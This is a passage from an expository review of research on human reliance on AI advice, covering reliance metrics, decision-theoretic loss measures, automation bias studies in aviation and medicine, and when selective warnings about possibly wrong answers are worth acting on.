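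A score for appropriate reliance can rise even if people get no better at telling right advice from wrong. When most of the advice is right, people can raise their score just by following more of it. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised such a score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But their effect on how often people followed the advice didn't differ measurably between right and wrong advice, so the gain isn't evidence that people had become better at distinguishing them.

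### Switching to right advice and resisting wrong advice

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) proposed two measures instead of one. The researchers ask people for an answer before showing them the advice, and count only the cases in which the answer and the advice differ.

relative AI reliance = switches from a wrong answer to right advice ÷ all cases with a wrong first answer and right advice

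relative self-reliance = right answers kept despite wrong advice ÷ all cases with a right first answer and wrong advice

They leave out the cases of agreement because, as with the man who had suspected ringworm all along, these reveal little about reliance.

Schemmer and colleagues tested the measures on 200 people, who each judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. After each judgment, participants saw the AI's prediction and could change their answer. The model was 86% accurate, but the researchers chose the reviews so that half of its predictions on them were wrong. Half of the participants also saw highlights on the words that had influenced the prediction.

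Relative AI reliance was 29.6% without the highlights and 38.9% with them, while relative self-reliance was 71.9% without them and 69.5% with them. Schemmer and colleagues conclude that highlights can reduce under-reliance. They also take the high relative self-reliance in the group without highlights as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice.

That second conclusion doesn't follow. The first group kept 71.9% of their right answers when the advice was wrong, so they followed wrong advice about 28% of the time. They followed right advice about 30% of the time, which is almost the same. They were reluctant to change their minds. With highlights, people followed about 31% of the wrong advice and 39% of the right advice, so the highlights may have helped them tell the two apart. But the rise in relative AI reliance was only just significant, and the margins of error were too wide to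 rule out a fall of several points in relative self-reliance.

Adding the two percentages is a quick check for this problem. Someone who ignores the quality of advice will follow right and wrong advice equally often, so her percentages will add up to about 100, whether she follows everything, nothing or half. A total above 100 means she follows right advice more often than wrong advice. The totals in the hotel experiment were about 101 without highlights and 108 with them.

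The experiment gives another reason not to depend on trust scores. Average trust was about 4.4 out of 7 in both groups, even though their relative AI reliance differed. People with more trust switched to right advice slightly more often but resisted wrong advice slightly less often. If trust caused these differences, a warning that lowered trust would make people resist wrong advice more often but switch to right advice less often.

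Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that people asked for a first answer may stick to it, which could explain why so few in this experiment switched to correct advice. Someone who asks a chatbot before forming a view has no first answer to stick to, and may well follow its advice more often.

### One hundred disagreements

Suppose a user and an AI adviser disagree about 100 yes-or-no questions. The AI is right in 70 cases and the user in the other 30. If she follows the AI every time, she gets 70 right.

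Now suppose a notice makes her generally more cautious, and she follows a random 70% of the AI's answers. She can expect to follow 49 of its 70 right answers. She keeps her own answer in the other 30 cases and is right in nine of them, so she has 58 right answers in total.

Suppose instead that a warning appears on 30 of the AI's answers, 21 of which are wrong, and that she follows only the other 70, of which 61 are right. She keeps her own answer in the 30 remaining cases and is right in 21 of them, for a total of 82 correct answers.

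| | Follows every answer | Follows a random 70% | Follows the 70 without a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers from the AI | 70 | 49 | 61 |
| Right answers of her own | 0 | 9 | 21 |
| Total right | 70 | 58 | 82 |
| Relative AI reliance | 70 ÷ 70 = 100% | 49 ÷ 70 = 70% | 61 ÷ 70 = 87% |
| Relative self-reliance | 0 ÷ 30 = 0% | 9 ÷ 30 = 30% | 21 ÷ 30 = 70% |

General caution raised her relative self-reliance from 0% to 30%, but she lost 21 right answers to save nine. The percentages in each of the first two columns add up to 100 because she didn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. They add up to 157 in the last column because she was more likely to accept an answer when it was right.

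Schoeffer and colleagues give a formula for the middle column. If an AI's accuracy is *a* and a person follows a random share *f* of its answers, she can expect to be right in this share of cases:

(1 − *a*) + (2*a* − 1) × *f*

When *a* and *f* are both 0.7, this is 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7, or 0.58. For every ten answers she rejects at random, she gets four fewer right on average.

Schemmer and colleagues also work out when a person who can overrule the AI does better than the AI alone. The number of right answers she saves has to be greater than the number she throws away:

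relative self-reliance × cases where she is right > (1 − relative AI reliance) × cases where the AI is right

With random caution, she saves nine and throws away 21, and the warning reverses those numbers. Schemmer and colleagues reserve the term "appropriate reliance" for results that beat both the AI alone and the person alone, which their own participants didn't achieve. This standard is too strict for someone who has no way to tell good advice from bad. They say that she should then follow whichever is more accurate, the AI or her own judgment, even though the result can't meet their definition.

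### Reliance loss and discrimination loss

A user who follows all of an AI's advice and a user who follows a random 70% of it both do worse than they could, but for different reasons. Guo, Wu and colleagues devised a way to separate these reasons in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024). They were dissatisfied with the usual definition of appropriate reliance, following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, because it can lead to contradictory conclusions. In many experiments, people with an AI's help do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they should follow it more. But when researchers examine the mistakes, they often find that most came from following wrong advice, which suggests that people should follow it less.

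Guo and colleagues start with the reliance level, which is how often a person follows the AI when the two disagree. In the example, it is 100% for the user who always follows the AI and 70% for the other two. They then compare four scores.

| Score | What it measures | Follows every answer | Follows a random 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational baseline, R₀ | The better of always following the AI and never following it | 70 | 70 |
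| Rational benchmark, R | The best expected score for someone who makes perfect use of the information about each case | 82 | 82 |
| Mis-reliant benchmark, Rₘ | The best expected score for someone with the same reliance level as the real person, who chooses perfectly which answers to follow | 70 | 82 |
| Behavioural performance, B | The real person's score | 70 | 58 |

The benchmark is 82 if the warning is the only clue to which answers are wrong. The AI is right in 61 of the 70 cases without a warning and in only nine of the 30 with one, so an ideal user would follow the first group and reject the second. The two kinds of loss are:

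reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) ÷ (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B) ÷ (R − R₀)

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too seldom overall, and discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. For the user who follows everything, the reliance loss is (82 − 70) ÷ 12, or 1, and the discrimination loss is zero. For the user who follows a random 70%, the reliance loss is zero, because the ideal user also follows the AI 70% of the time. Her discrimination loss is (82 − 58) ÷ 12, or 2, which is more than 1 because she did worse than she would have by following everything. A researcher who checked only how often she followed the AI would miss this loss.

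Guo and colleagues define "over-reliance" differently, as a reliance level higher than the ideal user's, so one decision to follow wrong advice doesn't prove that a person over-relies. They also measure the damage in points rather than by the distance from the ideal level, because that distance may not affect the score. For example, if a person and an AI are both guessing, any reliance level gives the same poor score.

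The result depends heavily on what the person could have known. Suppose the cautious user never sees the warnings and has no other clue to which answers are wrong. The best possible score is then 70, and anybody who rejects 30 answers can expect to get only 58 right. Her decisions are the same as before, but all 12 of the points she loses are now due to her reliance level, and she should follow the AI more. The formulas no longer work in this case, because R − R₀ is zero. A researcher who wants to know what kind of warning would help her has to find out what she could already see.

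The benchmark is hard to calculate in real experiments because every hotel review is different and nobody knows how informative each one is. Guo and colleagues used a method that sets the benchmark too high, because it lets the ideal user learn from the experiment's own outcomes. They then checked their conclusions with a second method, which groups similar cases together and sets the benchmark too low.

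Psychologists make a similar distinction when they study how people detect faint signals. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies it to people who check an AI's work. Sensitivity is how well they separate errors from true statements, and the criterion is how readily they reject a statement of either kind. Over-reliance is a criterion that is too lenient for the stakes, and reflexive suspicion is one that is too strict. The formula for sensitivity is:

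sensitivity = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of true statements wrongly rejected)

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. The user who follows the warnings rejects 70% of the AI's wrong answers and 13% of its right ones, so her sensitivity is about 1.7. The user with random caution rejects 30% of both right and wrong answers, so her sensitivity is zero. The best criterion depends on how common errors are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. A pharmacist should therefore reject more of an AI's dose suggestions than a cook does of its herb suggestions, even if both are equally good at spotting errors.

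### Three experiments reanalysed

Guo and colleagues applied their method to data from three well-known experiments. In the first, by Lai and Tan, people judged hotel reviews with different kinds of AI help. The AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal user would have gained very little from considering their judgments as well as the AI's. Guo and colleagues conclude that the experiment was poorly suited to studying whether people and AI can do better together than either can alone.

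They also compared participants who saw a heatmap of important words with those who saw the AI's overall accuracy. Reliance loss was similar, but discrimination loss was smaller for those who saw the accuracy figure. This is surprising, since the figure was the same for every review. The figure may have encouraged people to follow the AI when they were unsure and to keep their own answers when they were confident. But the formulas divide by the gap between the baseline and the benchmark, so a minor difference in scores looks large when that gap is small.

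The second experiment, by Bansal and colleagues, used questions from an American law school admission test and an AI that was about as accurate as the participants. Explanations improved people's decisions when the AI was right and worsened them when it was wrong, so Bansal and colleagues suspected over-reliance. The reanalysis confirms that people followed the AI more often than an ideal user would have, but this reduced their scores very little. Nearly all of their loss was discrimination loss. A general warning to trust the AI less would have addressed only the over-reliance, and it could easily have lowered their scores if it had led them to reject the AI's correct answers.

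In the third study, by Fogliato and colleagues, people estimated whether defendants would be arrested again. Some saw the AI's prediction immediately, and others made their own estimate first. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy. According to Guo and colleagues, people who answered first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. The number of times they followed the AI was closer to ideal, but they were no better at choosing when to follow it.

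These results support the distinction, but Guo and colleagues admit that it is harder to use in practice, because a measure to reduce one loss will probably affect the other. Discrimination loss can occur either because a person misjudges how likely the AI is to be right about a case or because she misjudges how likely she is to be right herself. A warning about the AI can help with the first misjudgment. But if she is overconfident about her knowledge of tax law, she may respond to the warning by replacing the AI's doubtful answer with a worse one of her own.

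### Three definitions in 22 experiments

Researchers haven't agreed on which of these measures to use. Raees and Papangelis found three views of appropriate reliance in the 22 experiments they examined. Ten experiments used the "traditional" view, which is based only on whether the advice and the final decision were right. Another ten used Schemmer and colleagues' approach, and two used a "dominance" view, which is based on whether the AI's influence did good or harm.

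The choice of definition changes the results. Suppose a woman gives a wrong answer, the AI gives the same wrong answer and she sticks to it. The traditional view counts this as over-reliance, although she would have made the mistake without the AI. Schemmer and colleagues don't count it at all. The dominance view calls it "detrimental reliance". If she instead switches from a wrong answer to correct advice, the dominance view calls this "beneficial over-reliance", which would be a contradiction under the other two definitions.

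The experiments also tested ways to improve reliance, such as second opinions and displays of the AI's uncertainty. Raees and Papangelis count positive effects on appropriate reliance in seven studies, negative effects in five and no clear effect in six. These totals don't show how well any particular method works, because the studies tested different methods and used different measures. Seven of the 22 studies simulated the AI instead of using a real one. Nearly all the participants were laypeople, and in almost half of the studies the task was unrelated to their expertise.

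Most of this research also uses tasks with one right answer. Raees and Papangelis point out that the output of generative AI often has no fixed right answer, and that researchers have barely begun to develop measures for it.

### Decisions without a known right answer

Some critics see the lack of a right answer as a reason to doubt the whole approach. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, imagine a hiker who reaches a fork in the trail as a thunderstorm approaches. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true. The hiker follows the advice, finds no trees to shelter under, slips on the wet ground and injures their head. Benk and Sokol ask whether the decision was good because the recommendation was correct, or bad because the hiker was injured.

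Benk and Sokol argue that measures of calibrated trust assume that somebody knows which answers are correct, that the standard for judging them stays the same, and that the options and goals are settled in advance. They call problems that meet these conditions "small-world" problems and accept that calibration is useful there. In "large-world" problems, people may not know all their options or even what they want. The hiker, for example, could also have waited for the fog to clear, turned back or called someone with more experience. Benk and Sokol think that Guo and colleagues' method works only once the problem has been defined, when the hardest part of the decision is already over.

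In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) use decision theory to set out what an experiment needs before anyone can conclude that its participants decided badly. The experiment must have an uncertain state of the world, information about that state, a set of possible actions and a rule for scoring them. Participants must know enough about all of these to work out the best choice. Hullman and colleagues reviewed 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions, 39 of which concluded that people's decisions were flawed. Only 10 of the 39 had given participants enough information to justify that conclusion.

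On this account, researchers should judge a decision by what the person could have known, not by how it turned out. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, when participants did learn the right answers, those whose chatbot had been right four times out of four followed its wrong fifth answer 67% of the time, compared with 21% for those whose chatbot had been wrong all four times. The first group had good reason to believe their chatbot and could not have predicted the error from its record, but judging by results would rate their reliance as much less appropriate than the second group's.

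The reply also deals with much of the hiker's case. The tool correctly identified the shorter path, but the hiker needed to know which was safer. A researcher could include the storm among the states of the world, waiting and turning back among the actions, and injuries in the score. Records of earlier hikes might then give a rough probability of injury on each path. The hiker's mistake would be to treat advice about distance as advice about safety. A notice that the recommendation ignored the weather could have prevented this, but a figure for the tool's accuracy in measuring distance would have made things worse.

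The reply is weaker when a person's goals change. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether to take a better-paid job in another city, and during the conversation she comes to think that money matters less to her than living near her sister. A researcher could score her decision by the goals she had at the start or by those she had at the end, and might get opposite results. Decision theory requires a scoring rule but provides no way to choose between these two. An experiment with a fixed list of options also can't show whether the chatbot made her overlook a better one, such as asking her present employer for a raise.

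Benk and Sokol complain that the standard set by Hullman and colleagues excludes the situations that matter most. Researchers can still describe how people make decisions in those situations, but they would need another standard to say that somebody decided badly. Benk and Sokol suggest judging how well the structure of a decision represents the person's goals, but they don't offer a way to measure this. They also concede that most people would find it absurd to call the hiker's choice a success after a head injury.

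Many questions that people ask AI advisers do have right answers, such as what dose of a medicine to take, what this year's tax rates are and whether a rash is ringworm. The measures in this section suit those questions well. The woman with the job offer may also ask what her salary would be after tax and what a flat costs in the new city. A researcher can measure whether a warning helps her spot mistakes in those figures, but not whether it helps her decide whether to move.

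## Automation bias: why people accept wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated recommendation instead of finding and weighing the evidence oneself. Two kinds of error are typical of it. Suppose the woman with the job offer asks a chatbot what her salary would be after tax, and the figure is too high. If she plans her budget around it, she makes an error of commission, which means acting on wrong advice. Now suppose the figure is right, but the chatbot doesn't mention that the job has no pension, although her offer letter makes this clear. If she never notices, she makes an error of omission, which means missing something because the system did not flag it. A warning could prevent the error of commission by making her doubt the figure. It is harder to see how a warning attached to an answer could make her notice something the answer leaves out.

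### Twelve failures in a simulated cockpit

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, tested 80 students in a simulated flight, half of them with a computer aid. Skitka describes the experiment in more detail in *Automation*, a report to NASA. The students used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target. They also had to watch gauges and a map, and press a button whenever a gauge went into the red or their aircraft passed a landmark. The aid announced these events and told them what to do. Over eight flights, it failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The students knew that the aid could fail in both ways and that the gauges and map were always right.

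Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while those without it missed 0.18. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and 23% of them followed all six.

The averages in Skitka's report show that students with the aid did better over all 100 events than students without it, but worse on the events where the aid failed. The abstract of the 1999 paper reports that people without the aid outperformed those with it, which is true of those failures but not overall.

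| Events | Correct without the aid | Correct with the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled properly | 71.85 | 83.03 |
| 6 that the aid failed to announce | 5.82 | 3.56 |
| 6 with a wrong instruction | about 6 | 2.08 |
| All 100 | 83.68 | 88.67 |

The aid led to about 11 extra correct responses and about six extra errors. Someone who always followed it would have got 88 right, so the students gained almost nothing from having gauges and a map that were never wrong.

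### Not looking, or looking and not believing

A student who followed a wrong instruction might not have looked at the gauges, or might have looked and believed the computer. Skitka tried to find out which by giving 200 other students written scenarios about an aircraft, a car and a nuclear power plant. In each, a computer and the gauges disagreed, and the students knew how reliable each source was. On a scale from −1 (always following the gauges) to +1 (always following the computer), the averages were 0.01, −0.01 and 0.04. Students generally showed no preference for the computer when told about the conflict, so Skitka concludes that the students in the simulated flight had probably not looked at the gauges.

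In the aircraft scenario, one group of students favoured the computer and another favoured the gauges, so their preferences cancelled out in the average. In the car and power plant scenarios, students tended to follow whichever source indicated that they should act, for example by stopping the car, over the one that implied they could carry on. In the simulated flight, the aid's advice was always to act, while the gauges often gave no reason to. Some of the errors of commission may therefore have had little to do with faith in computers.

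*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of earlier research, attributes both kinds of error to attention. People with several tasks give less attention to whatever the machine seems to be handling. Each time the machine is right, not checking does no harm, so the habit grows stronger. The review also discusses experiments in which people called up readings that contradicted an aid but followed the aid anyway, apparently without taking in what they had seen. If so, making people open the evidence doesn't guarantee that they will use it.

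This account fits errors of omission particularly well, but it doesn't easily explain one of Skitka's results. If students with the aid had moved their attention from the gauges to following the target with the joystick, they should have followed it better. They did no better than students without the aid, and they reported putting in just as much effort.

### Effort, belief and responsibility

Another explanation is that people save effort by accepting the answer they are given. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to an AI system as its output becomes harder to check. That fits this explanation, but people may also defer because harder questions leave them less sure of their own answers.

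People may also accept wrong advice because they believe that the machine is better than they are. In the simulated flight, students who thought that the aid made them more accurate made more errors of both kinds. But on average, students estimated that the aid announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. Most of them already knew that it was imperfect, so a notice telling them this would have added very little.

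Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors. The correlation was 0.44 for omissions and 0.66 for commissions. But the students reported this feeling after the flights, so some may have stopped checking for another reason and then described it as handing over responsibility.

Skitka ran a second experiment with 144 students, who flew either alone or in pairs. Pairs and individuals did not differ in how many errors they made, so adding a colleague didn't help. Pairs should have made more errors if people leave the checking to each other, or fewer if two people notice more than one person does. The result doesn't rule out that people hand responsibility to a machine.

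In the same experiment, neither an order to verify every instruction nor the word "Verify" displayed beside each one reduced errors. Teaching students about the two kinds of error reduced errors of commission from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but had no effect on omissions. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) object to the term "over-reliance" because it can hide the different causes of these mistakes. They warn that the usual remedies, training and new procedures, don't address every cause.

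### When accepting advice is a reasonable bet

Checking takes time, and most of the time it finds nothing. A person who wants to make the best use of her time should check advice when:

chance that the advice is wrong × chance that checking reveals it × cost of the mistake > cost of checking

Suppose a chatbot is wrong 6% of the time, and checking an answer takes a minute and always reveals any mistake. Each check saves an average of 0.6 minutes if a mistake would waste ten minutes, and 18 minutes if it would waste five hours, so only the second check saves more time than it takes. Somebody who accepts the chatbot's answer about a film's running time but looks up a tax deadline may therefore be making sensible choices both times, even though she would accept a mistake about the film that an experimenter had planted.

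The students in the simulated flight took part for course credit, so they had little to lose from a mistake, and checking the gauges meant looking away from the target. Professional pilots have far stronger reasons to check, but Mosier and colleagues found that they also made these errors, and that more experienced pilots were more likely to overlook problems the automation had failed to detect.

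This argument can't excuse every error. If the bet is reasonable, people should check more when the stakes are higher, when checking is easier or when an answer looks odd. They also need to know roughly how often the adviser is wrong, and someone who never checks won't notice if the adviser gets worse.

### Radiologists and physicians

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. They gave each one a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious it looks. The radiologists had the evidence in front of them, along with a suggested category for each mammogram. They believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten were all correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

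| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The figures don't show how well they would have done without suggestions, so the gap in accuracy between right and wrong suggestions combines the benefit of the right ones with the harm of the wrong ones. The radiologists had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row and had no reason to expect that nearly a third of the rest would be wrong.

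Anchoring explains this better than attention to another task, which can't explain much because reading the mammogram was the task. Anchoring means adjusting too little from a value one has been given. The boundaries between BI-RADS categories require judgment, so a radiologist who sees "category 2" first may look for reasons to agree with it.

But people can also give up an answer they reached before seeing any advice. Many did so in the experiment by Jones and colleagues, although they had been confident and right. Anchoring should have made them more likely to keep their first answer.

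Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, compared several ways of presenting advice. They asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases, either alone or with advice from GPT-4, including its mistakes. When GPT-4 gave one diagnosis with little or no explanation, radiologists followed 25% to 31% of its wrong diagnoses. When it added step-by-step reasoning, they followed about 30%. When it ranked the five most likely diagnoses, they followed a wrong first choice 63% to 80% of the time.

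Doctors learn to consider several diagnoses so that they don't settle on one too early. Perhaps the ranked list made radiologists think this had already been done. But each format produced only four to seven wrong diagnoses, not always on the same cases, and radiologists may have made some of the same mistakes without AI. The overall scores are firmer evidence. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, despite the model's mistakes.

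In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) deliberately put errors in some of the ChatGPT recommendations they offered to physicians. The 44 physicians, all in Pakistan, had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult the recommendations. For half of the physicians, the recommendations contained serious errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of the physicians consulted them, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given flawed ones, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. Their first-choice diagnoses were right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively.

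These averages cover all six patients, but only three of the cases contained errors. If the errors affected only those three, the adjusted loss on them was about 28 points. The course did not fully prevent automation bias, but every physician in the trial had taken it, so the results can't show whether it helped.

Better information about the advice may help more. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) describes a similar trial with 72 AI-trained physicians, who all had access to recommendations that contained errors in three of six cases. Half also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a rating of each recommendation, calculated from the judgments of three other language models. This half scored 7.6 points higher than the other, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. Because the trial tested the accuracy figure and the ratings together,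 it is unclear which of them helped.

Expertise seems to protect people mainly by helping them recognise a wrong answer when they examine it. That would explain why the very experienced radiologists resisted more of the wrong suggestions, but the experienced pilots missed problems that nobody had pointed out. Experts may also have less to gain from good advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a 2025 study of blood disorders, a language model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists. Biased suggestions removed much of the improvement.

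### Cognitive surrender

People who ask chatbots for help with reasoning sometimes adopt the output with minimal scrutiny, in place of both intuition and deliberate thought. Shaw and Nave (2026) call this "cognitive surrender" in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. They ran three experiments with 1,372 people, using puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

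Participants solving puzzles could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly set up to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly. In the first experiment, access to the chatbot raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by 15 points when it was wrong. *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that people accepted the chatbot's wrong answers about 80% of the time. Later experiments added either time pressure or feedback and payment for correct answers, but the chatbot's wrong answers still made people less accurate.

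"Surrender" may make this sound worse than it is. With a gain of 25 points from correct advice and a loss of 15 from wrong advice, people would benefit on average from any chatbot that was right more than 37.5% of the time, and current chatbots do far better than that on short puzzles. Shaw and Nave's finding that using the chatbot made people more confident even when it led them to a wrong answer is more worrying, because people should know that advice can be wrong even when it is reasonable to accept it.

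Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments in which 3,132 participants could admit ignorance and the AI advice was wrong. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* that "I don't know" fell from 44% of answers to 3%, and correct answers from 27% to 9%. If all the other answers were wrong, wrong answers rose from 29% to 88%.

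Many of these people had no answer of their own for the advice to override. Right advice would presumably have replaced "I don't know" just as easily and left them better off. But a person who knows that she doesn't know the dose of a medicine will probably ask a pharmacist, and wrong advice can remove her reason to ask by making her confident in a wrong answer. Paying people for accuracy weakened the effect without removing it, so saving effort is probably part of the explanation but can't easily account for the rest.

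### When experts do better with AI

Gommers and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report that AI also improved experts' work in a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women. An AI system scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read each mammogram, or two if it had one of the highest scores. In the comparison group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and didn't cause more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common with AI, although that difference could be due to chance. Earlier results from the trial showed that AI reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

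This is consistent with the results of Dratsch and colleagues, whose most striking figures cover only the cases in which the suggestion was wrong. The Swedish figures include every case, and a system that is usually right can do a lot of good overall even if it makes people worse at catching its mistakes. In the simulated flight, students gained about 0.13 correct responses for each event that the aid handled properly and lost about 0.52 for each one that it didn't. At those rates, the aid would help as long as it failed on fewer than about one event in five. It failed on 12 in 100, so it helped overall. Dratsch and colleagues, by contrast, made 30% of the later suggestions wrong, and Qazi and colleagues put errors into half of the cases. The break-even point would differ for radiologists, and people might check more if an aid failed more often, but planted errors at these rates are a poor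 guide to the overall effect of a good system.

The Swedish AI also did a different job from the one in Dratsch's study, where radiologists saw a suggested answer to the question they had to decide. It marked where radiologists should look and indicated which mammograms needed a second reader, so it directed their attention as well as influencing their judgment. That should help when the marks are in the right places, though radiologists may look less carefully at unmarked areas.

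Automation bias could still have occurred in the Swedish trial. Screening with AI missed about one cancer in five, and the totals don't show how many of these a radiologist would have found if the AI had not given the mammogram a low score.

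## Warnings as alarms: hit rates, false alarms and the cost of checking

The Swedish screening system picked out the mammograms that most needed a second reader. A selective warning does a similar job for an AI adviser's answers by appearing only with those that seem likely to be wrong. Like a smoke alarm, it can give a false alarm on a correct answer or miss a wrong one. How informative a warning is depends on how often it makes each of these errors and how often the adviser is wrong.

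### What a warning reveals about an answer

The hit rate, *h*, is the share of wrong answers that get a warning. The false-alarm rate, *f*, is the share of right answers that get one. The error rate, *e*, is the share of all answers that are wrong. Of all the adviser's answers, a share *he* are wrong and carry a warning, and a share *f*(1 − *e*) are right and carry one anyway. The chance that an answer with a warning is wrong is therefore:

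P(wrong | warning) = *he* ÷ (*he* + *f*(1 − *e*))

The table shows what a detector with a hit rate of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1 does with 1,000 answers from three advisers.

| | 30% of answers wrong | 5% wrong | 1% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers with a warning | 240 | 40 | 8 |
| Right answers with a warning | 70 | 95 | 99 |
| Chance that an answer with a warning is wrong | 77% | 30% | 7% |
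| Chance that an answer without a warning is wrong | 8.7% | 1.2% | 0.2% |

The detector has the same hit rate and false-alarm rate in all three columns, but a smaller share of its warnings are correct as the adviser improves, because there are fewer mistakes to catch and more right answers to flag wrongly. Once the adviser is wrong less than one time in nine, most of this detector's warnings are false alarms. For 77% of its warnings to be correct when the adviser is wrong 5% of the time, its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to about 1.2%.

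In practice the detector might also get worse. Ibrahim and colleagues argued that better models make mistakes that are harder to spot. If that applies to detectors as well as people, the detector's hit rate will fall along with the model's error rate.

A standing notice appears with every answer, so *h* and *f* are both 1, and the formula gives *e* ÷ (*e* + 1 − *e*), which is *e*. The notice therefore doesn't change the probability that an answer is wrong. The same is true of any warning that is equally likely to appear on right and wrong answers. Somebody who thought the adviser never made mistakes could still learn from the notice that it does, but not which answers to doubt.

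### When a warning is worth acting on

The earlier rule about when to check advice can be turned into a cut-off:

check when P(wrong) > cost of checking ÷ loss avoided

The loss avoided is the average amount a check saves when the answer is wrong. If checking takes two minutes and always prevents a mistake that would waste an hour, it is worthwhile when the chance of error is above 2 ÷ 60, or 3.3%. A woman whose chatbot is wrong 5% of the time should check the answers with warnings, which are wrong 30% of the time, and accept the others, which are wrong 1.2% of the time.

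Without a detector, every answer would have a 5% chance of being wrong. That is above the cut-off, so she should check all 1,000, which would take 2,000 minutes. With the detector, she spends 270 minutes checking 135 answers and loses 600 minutes to the ten mistakes it misses, for a total of 870 minutes. The detector saves her almost 19 hours even though 70% of its warnings are false.

If the chatbot were wrong 30% of the time, she should ignore the detector and check everything, because even the answers without warnings would be wrong 8.7% of the time. She should also ignore it if very little is at stake. If a mistake about a film's running time would waste only five minutes, the cut-off is 40%, and at an error rate of 5% even an answer with a warning isn't worth checking. A warning should change her decision only when the cut-off lies between the error rates for answers with and without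 warnings.

Sometimes she can't check and has to choose between the chatbot's answer and her own. In the first example of 100 questions, she was right on 60% of them on her own. If her chatbot is wrong on 30% of questions, an answer with a warning is right only 23% of the time, so she should prefer her own. But if the chatbot is wrong on 5%, an answer with a warning is still right 70% of the time, so she should follow it. This assumes that she is no worse than usual on the questions that trigger warnings, which may be optimistic. As advisers improve, a warning becomes a weaker reason to reject an answer, though it may remain a good reason to check it.

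### Error rates in medical advice

A study of medical advice gives some realistic values for *e*. For *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a test from 100 cases in which primary care doctors had asked a specialist for advice, with ten variants of each. Doctors rated how much good or harm 4,249 possible actions would do. Wu and colleagues then scored the advice of 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before they answer. The advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. With the detector described above, 19% of warnings would be true for the system with the lowest rate of severe harm and 72% for the system with the highest.

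These error rates come from cases hard enough for a doctor to want a specialist's opinion, so they don't apply to everyday questions. The grading was also strict about actions a model implied but didn't state. But an error counted as severe only if three doctors independently rated it so, and the range leaves out milder errors. For questions from patients, *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a study by Draelos and colleagues, who found unsafe answers to between 5% and 13% of 222 questions. They tested older models, so 5% is a reasonable figure for a calculation, though not a precise estimate for any current chatbot.

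More than 80% of the severe errors in the NOHARM test were omissions, such as failing to recommend an important test. If a detector that looks for false statements catches 80% of the harmful recommendations but none of the omissions, its overall hit rate is at most about 0.16. At an error rate of 5% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, answers with a warning would then be wrong about 8% of the time and answers without one nearly 5% of the time. Both figures are above the 3.3% cut-off, so the woman could no longer use the warning to decide which answers she could safely leave unchecked.

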